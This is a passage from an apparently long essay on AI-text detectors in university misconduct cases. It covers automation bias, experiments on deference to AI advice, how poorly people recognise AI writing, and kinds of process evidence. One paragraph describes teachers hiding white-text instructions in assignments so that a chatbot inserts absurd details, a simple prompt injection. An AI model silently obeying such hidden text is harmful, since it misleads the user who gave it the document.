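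A threshold treats equal scores alike, but two students with equal scores may not be like cases, since one may have had permission and the other not. Consistent software can also keep wrongly flagging the same few students because of their style, while a series of different instructors might not. A fixed rule also still contains human choices. Crootof and colleagues mention an experiment in which programmers had to make many decisions just to turn a speed limit into code.

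If a detector were nearly perfect and AI were banned outright, a score threshold would be a good way to settle who wrote the text. It might even be an acceptable way to impose small, fixed penalties, much as many drivers accept a fine from a speed camera. The case for a threshold weakens as the penalty grows and the rule gains exceptions.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Crootof and colleagues call it a trap to compromise by giving software the tasks that need consistency and people the tasks that need flexibility, because each part changes how the other performs. The result can easily combine human slowness and prejudice with the software's rigidity.

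Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies can do harm. He first objects that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, a claim based largely on experiments on deference to automated advice. Because they can't, he argues, their presence gives a false sense of security, and agencies adopt flawed tools without dealing with the flaws. When harm follows, the vendor and the agency can blame the overseer.

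Crootof and colleagues describe a naval accident that shows how this can happen. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering because the screen showed it in type too small for either helmsman to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. An instructor with 150 essays to mark and a detector that the university switched on is in a similar position, with much less at stake. The vendor has warned against relying on the score alone, and the policy requires a person to decide, but nobody has given the instructor time to check the flags.

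*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that exempting systems from regulation when a human plays a role creates an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), having a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

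Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only if the public approved. A university could do something similar by putting the evidence to its senate, with students present, before it enables a detector.

Some researchers accept that oversight often fails but think it can be made to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks at how the system's design, the overseer and the working environment help or hinder oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats effectiveness as something to design and evaluate, and includes the risks that human intervention introduces. This approach is reasonable, but the researchers who take it concede much of Green's point, since a rule that merely puts a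 person in the process meets none of these conditions.

Another reply is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human, including giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking the blame and slowing things down. A panel member who rarely spots a wrong flag may still give the student a proper hearing. But this reply works only if the panel member has the power to reject the flag, because otherwise the flag has already determined the outcome before the student is heard.

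Green's critique applies most directly when a person approves a detector's result. An instructor who decides the case afresh is not overseeing the detector in the same sense, but the critique still applies to the managers who chose to use a detector to start cases.

### Exclude detectors, or use them under rules?

Written policies that address detectors tend to exclude them. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 institutional policy documents, of which 32 do not address detectors. Of the other 23, 16 avoid or ban them, five treat their output as an indicator but never as sole evidence, and one relies on supervised or locked-down assessment instead. Only United Arab Emirates University requires staff to run detectors.

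Bassett and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, argue in detail for excluding detector scores. Nobody can check a detector's result in a real case because the essay's true origin is unknown, so staff look for support in formulaic phrasing, a second detector, a chatbot's answer to the same question or a change from the student's earlier style. They argue that this evidence either shares the detector's assumptions or looks convincing only because the detector had already flagged the essay. They give no weight to a confession under pressure. Students can hardly prove they didn't use AI, since AI agents can now produce a convincing revision history. The university bears the burden of proof and doesn't know how common such misconduct is. Bassett and colleagues conclude that neither a score nor any combination of these indicators can ever show that a breach is more likely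 than not.

The best part of this argument is its warning about circular support, which instructors should take seriously, but its conclusion goes too far. Nobody can conclusively confirm who wrote a disputed text, but the balance of probabilities does not require conclusive proof, and a university does not need to know the exact base rate of AI-written papers. Bassett and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and falsely flags 1% of human ones. With those error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong once more than about 1.1% of papers are AI-written, and the share in many courses is probably well above that.

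A better objection is that the base rate describes the other students. A student with the same essay and the same flag could be cleared in a class with a base rate of 1% and convicted in one with 10%, only because of what their classmates did.

"Never" is also too strong for combinations of evidence. Suppose the odds of a breach start at 1 to 9, and three independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely when the student is guilty as when the student is innocent. The odds then become 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%. This calculation works when the evidence comes from different sources, but not when all three pieces come from the style of one text, as they often do in Bassett and colleagues' examples.

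Bassett and colleagues would reject even a detector with no false positives. In their example, it flags 23 of 50 reports, all correctly, but misses 11 that are entirely AI-generated. They say such a tool mainly identifies students who are bad at using AI or can't get the better tools. That is a fair complaint about unequal enforcement and about how far the grades on the other 27 reports can be trusted. But it doesn't defend the students whose reports were correctly flagged, because every kind of enforcement misses somebody.

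Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues for using detectors responsibly rather than banning them. Hao works at ETS, the testing organisation behind the Graduate Record Examination, and has helped to develop detectors. He concedes that every detector makes errors and that short or jointly written texts are hard to classify. But he considers bans an overreaction, partly to the small 2023 study of non-native writers, and remarks that we don't ban cars because of accidents. He wants institutions to agree on rules and explain them to students, so that instructors don't each invent their own. Instructors would supplement the score with evidence of how the text was written, such as keystroke logs, and compare take-home essays with writing done in class.

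The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because a car crash is obvious but a university may never learn that a flag was false. The university therefore can't easily count its errors and adjust its rules. Hao's chapter also concentrates on standardised tests, which have fixed questions, supervision and a large supply of authentic answers. He calls accurate detection in open environments an unresolved challenge, and most coursework is written in such environments. Even on two fixed test questions, detectors needed updating. When Hao trained detectors on essays from different OpenAI models, those trained on older models generally struggled with essays from GPT-5, while one trained on essays from all the models did very well.

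The two positions are closer than they first appear, since neither accepts a score as proof and both favour changes to how students are assessed. Karr and colleagues, whose tests left them pessimistic about detectors, would still allow the output as weak evidence alongside drafts, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. *AI Detection and Accountability* describes how Anna Mills, a writing teacher, uses detectors but tells students in the syllabus that the result is "a kind of statistical guess". Even Bassett and colleagues say the indicators they list as inadequate, including detector results, are flags that may warrant further investigation, which fits poorly with banning detectors altogether.

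A score that may start an inquiry but not support a finding is useful only if the investigator can set it aside when weighing the other evidence. If the score often sways people who see it, and training and rules can't prevent that, the case for keeping it from whoever decides is much stronger than Hao acknowledges.

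## Do instructors defer to the score?

No published experiment seems to have had instructors judge the same essays with and without a detector's flag, so nobody knows how often a score changes their minds. In the closest experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 251 judges compared pairs of texts by writers who had all used the same chatbot. The researchers had warned one writer in each pair that detection software would check the result. Judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, but they never saw a detector's result. Surveys such as *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools* (2025) measure how much teachers trust detectors, which is a poor guide to what they would do with a score. The useful evidence comes from studies of cockpits, hospitals and ordinary marking.

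### False alarms and missed problems

Psychologists who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s worried that pilots would rely on the computer instead of checking for themselves. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, divides the resulting automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't report it.

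An instructor makes a commission error by referring an honest student because of a false flag, and risks an omission error by giving a low-scoring essay no further thought. If Turnitin had returned an asterisk for Ines's essay instead of 64%, her instructor might never have looked up the two journal articles that don't exist.

Skitka's team measured both errors with 80 students who flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The team told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On another six events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.9 of them on average.

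Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it. A detector could likewise improve an instructor's decisions on average and still cause mistakes that the instructor would not have made alone.

Anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025), looks similar but doesn't require a machine. A colleague who said "I'd guess 64% of this is AI" could anchor an instructor as firmly as Turnitin does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect in pathologists who made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then revised their own. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.5, slightly less than they gave their own first estimate. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than theirs, and more so under time pressure.

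Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) defines it as a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm is as good or better. People also tend to hold a machine's failures against it, so an instructor who remembers one notorious false flag may dismiss a correct one. To separate these tendencies, an experimenter has to show people the same figure and change only its supposed source.

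### A wrong mark with the answer key in view

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a subject the teacher taught, a list showing which of the five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Software randomly chose whether the teacher would read that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, and whether the student had four right answers, which deserved 8, or one, which deserved 2. The proposed mark was therefore three points too harsh or three too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

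| Proposed mark of 5 | Correct mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, which raises the difference to 0.30 points. Random assignment should make such adjustments almost unnecessary, so it is a little awkward that they enlarge the effect by half, though they don't change its direction.

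For generous marks, the label made no significant difference. This result alone doesn't show that teachers treat the two cases differently, because the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both scenarios together, the label's effect did differ significantly between them.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were off by 1.4 points on average, nearly half of the harsh mark's three-point error. Some of that is probably anchoring, though some teachers may think that four right answers out of five don't deserve an 8. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every teacher saw a proposed mark. Still, a misconduct panel risks deferring to a colleague's confident accusation almost as readily as to software.

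On average, the teachers were neutral or mildly sceptical about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethically acceptable. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the study, rightly points out that these are averages and that nobody tested whether the most sceptical teachers resisted the AI's mark more. It cites *Bias in the Loop* for evidence that sceptics do catch more errors. In Skitka's simulation, too, students who thought the aid often gave bad instructions followed fewer of them. Distrust may therefore help an individual reviewer, but a university can't assume that its staff will check flags just because they are generally sceptical.

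The harsh AI mark had the clearest effect on teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, those in the humanities, and those who rated their own technological literacy highly. In each of these groups, the AI label added between 0.44 and 0.53 points to the error. Goulas and colleagues found no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics, or those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they are a weak basis for ranking teachers by age or subject. But the result gives a university no reason to assume that the people most comfortable with software will be the best at checking it.

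Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their main result. They attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more competent, yet teachers in both scenarios rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. They suggest that harshness narrowed this difference by making the AI look less incompetent, which is possible but doesn't mean teachers saw it as more able. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

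A flag resembles the harsh mark because it counts against the student. However, the teachers were marking an invented exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes. An instructor might be more careful before accusing a real student of cheating than before taking two points off a mark. On the other hand, the teachers had the answer key, while an instructor has no answer key to show who wrote an essay. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review about medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. By that reasoning, instructors would defer more to a detector than the teachers did to a wrong mark. Goulas and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty would make people defer more or push them to think for themselves.

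### Experts who give AI too little weight

Other experiments found that people use AI advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, for some the patient's clinical history, and for some both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' accuracy did not improve when they saw its predictions, but it did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

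The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but on the whole not far enough. The advice improved their accuracy when the AI's prediction was confident and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves but made confident ones less accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar when members of the public judged whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to accept its answer. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement, since they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as a theory of automation bias would predict, but this made their own judgements only slightly less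 accurate.

These results seem to conflict with a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%.

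Both findings can be true, because someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion gains too little from a good one and loses too much to a bad one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people relied on AI too little overall and were poor at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. Their ten datasets included medical diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. If instructors are like these participants, asking them to trust detectors more or less will not help much, because they need a way to recognise a wrong flag.

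### When a flagged essay "sounds like AI"

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake could matter more in misconduct cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, people who only give an AI's advice too little weight still benefit from it, but people who also count shared evidence twice can end up less accurate than they were without it.

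An instructor can easily do this with an essay. Take the earlier example of 10,000 submissions, 2% of which broke the rules. The software flagged 160 of those correctly and 98 honest essays falsely, so 62% of its flags were right. Suppose an instructor reads all the flagged essays, and 75% of the rule-breaking ones "sound like AI" to them. The value of this impression depends on how many of the 98 honest essays sound like AI too.

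| Flagged essays that sound like AI to the instructor | Rule-breaking | Honest | Share that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the impression is independent and fits 25% of honest flagged essays | 120 | about 25 | 83% |
| If the prose that misled the detector also misleads the instructor, so that it fits 75% of them | 120 | about 74 | 62% |

In the second case, the instructor's agreement adds no evidence, because the instructor is responding to the same smooth, predictable sentences that the software flagged. Even so, the instructor will probably feel surer. Bassett and colleagues warn about this circular support, which can happen even if the instructor has a low opinion of detectors. A version history is more useful because it provides evidence from outside the finished text, much as the patient's history gave the radiologists information that the X-ray couldn't.

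The double counting gets worse if the instructor sees the flag before reading the essay, since experiments with labels suggest that the flag could shape the impression. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between human and AI texts when they saw no labels. When they saw labels, they preferred the texts labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes similar experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses, in which evaluators favoured the version labelled as human although the texts were identical. These raters were judging quality, not guilt, but a flag works like a label reading "probably AI". An instructor who has seen it may start to find the prose hollow, and could give the essay a lower mark even if nobody ever accuses the student.

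### Reading the essay before seeing the score

If the order matters, an instructor could record a judgement before opening the detector's report. *First Impressions* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that it does. It found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's opinions most when people saw them first and when they were negative. People who had already read the customers' reviews often didn't change their opinion at all. A detector's flag is also negative, and instructors often see it before they read the essay.

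People who are confident in their first answer are also less likely to take advice, whether it is right or wrong. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's different answer by 42%. In Berger and colleagues' data, people whose own judgement conflicted with the AI's rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 34% of the time when it was right.

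That trade might suit misconduct cases, where a false accusation is worse than a missed cheat. But it protects students only if the instructor's first judgement is good. An instructor who has decided from the style alone that a chatbot wrote the essay may be just as unmoved by a low score. It would be safer to record a judgement about things the instructor can check, such as whether the sources exist and whether the argument matches what the student said in class.

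Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this procedure using existing human and AI judgements from ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with an average gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

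The procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's incorrect answer only 47% of the time. It also did badly in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified hardly better than chance. Instructors who judge essays by style may do hardly better than chance too. Since the procedure accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, a university that adopted it unchanged would convict every student whose honest prose misled both. Keeping the judgements separate is still a good idea, but agreement between them should lead to an inquiry rather than a finding of misconduct.

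### Warnings, training and a second reader

Many policies tell staff to verify what the software reports. Skitka tested this in a second flight simulation with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they had to, and explained to others what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

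The students who had heard the explanation followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those who had learned only that they could check. The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second crew member made no significant improvement. None of the measures reduced omission errors. This is discouraging for a university whose only safeguard is a sentence in its policy or a second signature on the form. But the second crew member was also busy with arithmetic problems, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a second reader with time to examine the case.

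Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested warnings in a setting closer to an office. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants using an AI dashboard that contained deliberate errors. In the first of two tasks, participants warned that the system could make mistakes opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight for those given no warning. They didn't choose better applicants, but all the groups already chose more than four of the five best on average, so there was little room to improve.

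General lessons in scepticism may even backfire. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy session didn't reduce students' over-reliance on AI and led them to ignore more of its correct recommendations. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the Greek experiment, argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing a training programme to teach this.

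Letting people experience the errors may work better. Kupfer and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people who had encountered a system's mistakes during training relied on it less afterwards. A university could have instructors investigate a mix of flagged essays, including some it knows are honest because they predate ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help instructors recognise false flags or only make them more suspicious of all flags.

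According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing users the reasons for an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. The highlighted sentences in Turnitin's report could similarly increase an instructor's trust in a wrong score, because they direct the instructor to the prose that set off the detector.

### Accountability and written reasons

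The best-known evidence that accountability helps comes from a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). As Kupfer and colleagues summarise it, people made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had already found that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more, though this may only mean that conscientious people both feel accountable and check things.

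Other results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance, although pilots who already felt accountable did check more.

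Kupfer and colleagues also told one group of participants that they were responsible for the hiring decision and would have to justify it later. These participants felt more responsible than the others, but they didn't check more of the dashboard's information or choose better applicants than people who had received only general instructions. If instructors respond the same way, naming one as the decision-maker will make it clear who is to blame for a wrong finding, but it won't make wrong findings less likely.

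That experiment also comes closest of these to testing written reasons, though not very close, because the participants expected to justify their choices but never had to. Writing the reasons might make an instructor notice that there is little to write. It might equally lead the instructor to write a paragraph about "generic phrasing" that they would never have written without the score. A stricter rule would require reasons that support the finding even with every mention of the detector and of how the prose sounds removed. Ines's instructor could meet that requirement, but an instructor with only a score and an uneasy feeling could not.

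## What evidence does a reviewer need besides the score?

An instructor who has to justify a finding without the score may rely on how the essay reads. That impression is useful evidence only if the instructor can recognise AI writing, and most people can't, though a few are very good at it.

### Can people recognise AI writing?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance. Average accuracy was 58% for personal statements, manuscripts and essays. Fiedler and Döpke tested 63 German lecturers, who recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Sixty trainee teachers who sorted essays in the style of 17-year-olds were right 49.9% of the time. Training may not help much. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026),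 a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites an experiment with an older model in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written work to five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Markers who weren't looking for AI missed 94% of it.

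The five admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did somewhat better. They rated up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given a random AI essay and a random human essay, the officers would find the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, 67.8% were, by GPTZero's classification. Since about half of all the essays were AI-written, an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was. Statisticians call this multiplier a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. The detector flag in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 80.

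Some readers do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. The four who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI. The five who often did caught 93% and mistook about 4%. These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, some of which the researchers had disguised, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

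An instructor deciding alone can't count on being that good. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader first and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so the five aren't a random sample of frequent users. One of them caught none of the disguised articles from the newest model tested, and another mistook 30% of the human articles in one round for AI. Over all 300 articles, their individual likelihood ratios ranged from about 7 to about 70. Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of skill either, since readers who did no better than chance rated theirs at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and the experts rated theirs at 4.4. The human articles also came from professional publications, and the AI articles came from models that have since been replaced.

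The University of Glasgow uses no detectors and tells staff that academic judgement is a more reliable basis for concern. That is plausible when a lecturer notices a source that doesn't exist, but the comparison by Isley and colleagues suggests that detectors are more reliable for determining who wrote the prose.

### Who comes under suspicion

Readers often begin to suspect AI when writing doesn't match what they expected. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 surveys of school and university students in Vermont with nearly 12,000 cases in which Wikipedia editors tagged a page as AI-generated. The students saw a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors, who are supposed to write neutrally, were suspicious of enthusiasm. The unskilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study also attributed neutral prose to AI, and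 were often wrong.

In a university, a marker may judge an essay against what they expect of the student. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* quotes a teaching assistant who found part of an essay too "posh" for a first-year. That is a fair reason to ask the student about the essay, but it also casts suspicion on a student who has improved quickly or whom the marker underestimated.

About 10% of American teenagers report that a teacher has falsely accused them of using AI, and the share is about twice as high among Black teenagers, according to figures that Chambers and Kelley cite. Education Week (2024) reported the same disparity from a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit. The survey relies on the teenagers' own judgment that an accusation was false. Because many teachers use detectors, it also can't separate the effect of teachers' suspicion from that of the software. The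 disparity is still a reason for schools to record which students their teachers refer, and why.

For *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, Nowak (2026) interviewed ten members of misconduct panels at the University of York in Britain. Several linked the growing number of cases to international students, and one said that many cases involved "students who struggle with English". They mostly blamed the university for admitting students without enough English, and they may be right that the growth in cases is linked to international students. But a panel that assumes international students are more likely to be guilty will convict honest ones on weaker evidence than it would require against anyone else.

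### One more piece of evidence in Ines's case

Suppose Ines's university is the one in the earlier example with a 10% base rate, where a flag makes it 90% likely that a chatbot wrote the prose. The table shows how one more piece of evidence would change that probability. Its percentages are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often honest and dishonest students can produce such evidence.

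| Further evidence | Share of AI-written flagged essays with it | Share of honest flagged essays with it | Probability that a chatbot wrote the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| A second detector flags the essay, and its errors are independent | 80% | 1% | 99.9% |
| A second detector flags the essay, but mostly repeats the first one's errors | 95% | 80% | 91% |
| A version history shows nine days of drafting | 5% | 60% | 43% |

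The version history is twelve times as likely if the student is innocent as if the student is guilty, which brings the probability of misconduct below one half. The second detector adds only one percentage point to the probability if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

In the 2023 test on English-test essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 20% of essays. Even if those detectors had caught every AI text, a unanimous result would have multiplied the odds of AI use by only about five, while treating the seven results as independent would have given a figure of about 31. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays, so an instructor who kept trying tools until one agreed would have ended up suspecting almost everybody. Glasgow also tells staff not to upload student work to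 outside detectors because doing so may breach data protection rules.

If two invented references like Ines's are three times as likely in an essay written by a chatbot as in one written by a student, they raise the probability that a chatbot wrote hers from 43% to 69%. Her clear explanation of the argument then lowers it to 36%, if students who wrote their own essays are four times as likely to give one as students who didn't. This last step may lower it too far, because a student who spent nine days reworking a chatbot's draft could have both a long history and a good grasp of the argument. On these numbers, the university can't find that a chatbot wrote her essay, but it can still find that she cited two articles that don't exist.

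### Drafts, version history and file metadata

Notes, drafts and version history are process evidence, which shows how the student made the work. A version history can show sentences changing over several days, or a finished page being pasted in all at once. For a programming assignment, dated code commits can serve the same purpose.

An honest student may have little editing history to show, because some people write by hand, dictate, paste in a draft from another program, or delete their notes. A dishonest student can retype a chatbot's answer from a second screen or have an AI agent build up the document gradually, so a natural typing pace doesn't prove that the student composed the text. An editing history is more convincing when it fits other facts, such as a paragraph that changed after a seminar or a source that was added the week the student borrowed it from the library.

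A version history is largely independent of a detector score, because the detector doesn't use any information about how the text developed. But the reviewer's interpretation of that history is independent of the score only if the reviewer decides beforehand what would look suspicious. A reviewer who already believes the score may treat one pasted quotation as proof of misconduct.

File metadata, such as the creation date, author's name and total editing time, is weaker evidence. Copying text into a new file can reset the dates, using a borrowed laptop can attach the wrong name, and leaving a document open overnight can add hours to the editing time. A student who cheated can also produce metadata that looks innocent. Metadata is most useful for testing a specific claim. If a student says she started the essay on Monday, an earlier version dated Monday supports her, while a file created on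 Thursday may only mean that she exported it that day.

### The viva

A viva, an oral interview about the submitted work, tests whether the student understands the essay, which isn't quite the same as whether the student wrote it. East Tennessee State University's guidance, *If AI Misconduct is Suspected*, recommends starting with curiosity instead of an accusation, for example by asking how the student arrived at a difficult idea. If the student explains it clearly, the work may well be genuine.

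Students who wrote every word can still do badly in a viva. They may be frightened, speaking a second language, or trying to remember a choice they made six weeks ago. A student who cheated can study the chatbot's essay the night before, and an able student who used a chatbot to save time may need no preparation. So a viva is best at catching students who handed in something they don't understand.

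The interview draws on evidence from outside the text, but the score may influence the interviewer. Someone who has seen "98%" can easily take a pause as a sign of guilt. This problem would be smaller if a person who doesn't know the score wrote the questions and marked the answers. A university could also hold the same interview with a few students whose work raised no concern, to learn how often honest students stumble.

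### Invented references

A reference to an article that doesn't exist is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it. It doesn't depend on the detector's analysis of style, so an instructor would find it just as damning in an essay with a low score. Bassett and colleagues reject most other indicators but accept that invented references suggest AI use. They add that the source of the references hardly matters, since submitting fabricated ones is itself misconduct.

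A reviewer still has to establish that the source is invented. A student may have copied a garbled citation from a website, or reference software may have merged two entries. A wrong page number or a misspelt author's name is an ordinary mistake. Ines's references show how she found her sources, but they are weaker evidence about who wrote her prose.

A careful cheat can pass this test by looking up each reference, or by using a chatbot that searches the web and cites real articles. Glasgow's list of warning signs therefore also includes real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. This mismatch takes longer to check, and many honest students misread their sources too.

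Some teachers try to produce this kind of evidence by hiding in the assignment, in tiny white type, an instruction to mention something absurd or cite a journal that doesn't exist. A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot may hand in the result without noticing the planted detail. Bassett and colleagues object that this is deceptive and will stop working as models improve. It can also catch an honest student whose screen reader reads the hidden words aloud.

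### Comparison with earlier work

East Tennessee State University advises instructors to collect short writing samples at the start of a course and keep them for comparison. Differences in vocabulary, sentence structure or depth can then suggest that someone else wrote a later essay.

Bassett and colleagues object to comparing a submission with the student's other writing because students' writing changes with feedback, illness, or a new subject or genre, and an instructor who is already suspicious will notice the differences and overlook the similarities. A paragraph written in class in 20 minutes will also be rougher than an essay revised for a week. A dishonest student can pass by asking a chatbot to imitate their earlier work, or by having used one to write the samples too. The comparison can also repeat the detector's error because both judge style, and the polished sentences that the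 software flagged may also look out of character to the instructor.

Earlier work is more useful for clearing a student. If Ines wrote the same smooth, predictable sentences in a supervised exam, the style of her essay is little reason to suspect a chatbot. If her university's detector also flagged that exam, the flag on her essay would be much weaker evidence. The similar style can remove the main reason to doubt that she wrote the essay, though it can't prove that she did.

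### What exam scores can show

Exam results seem to offer a cleaner comparison, since they don't depend on a reader's judgment of prose. A dispute at Brown University in 2026 was an unusually public test of this. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, let students take a closed-book midterm at home, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced a supervised final exam, and 27 of the 86 students dropped the course or missed the final. The remaining 59 averaged about 49, and Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

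A drop in the average can have innocent explanations, such as a harder final or more anxiety. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, therefore compared each student's midterm and final scores. If the final was harder for everybody, the students who did best on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final. The correlation between the two exams was roughly 0.4 to 0.7 in their models of the innocent explanations, but 0.06 in the real class (0 means no linear relationship). One student gained four points, and another fell from 100 to 0.

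To see whether 0.06 could be due to chance, they shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times. The real pairing looked no different from a random one. With only 59 students, this test would often miss a weak relationship, but more than 90% of the time it would detect one as strong as the innocent explanations predict. They also simulated classes with the same two averages, which reproduced the real pattern only when day-to-day luck accounted for more than half of the differences between scores.

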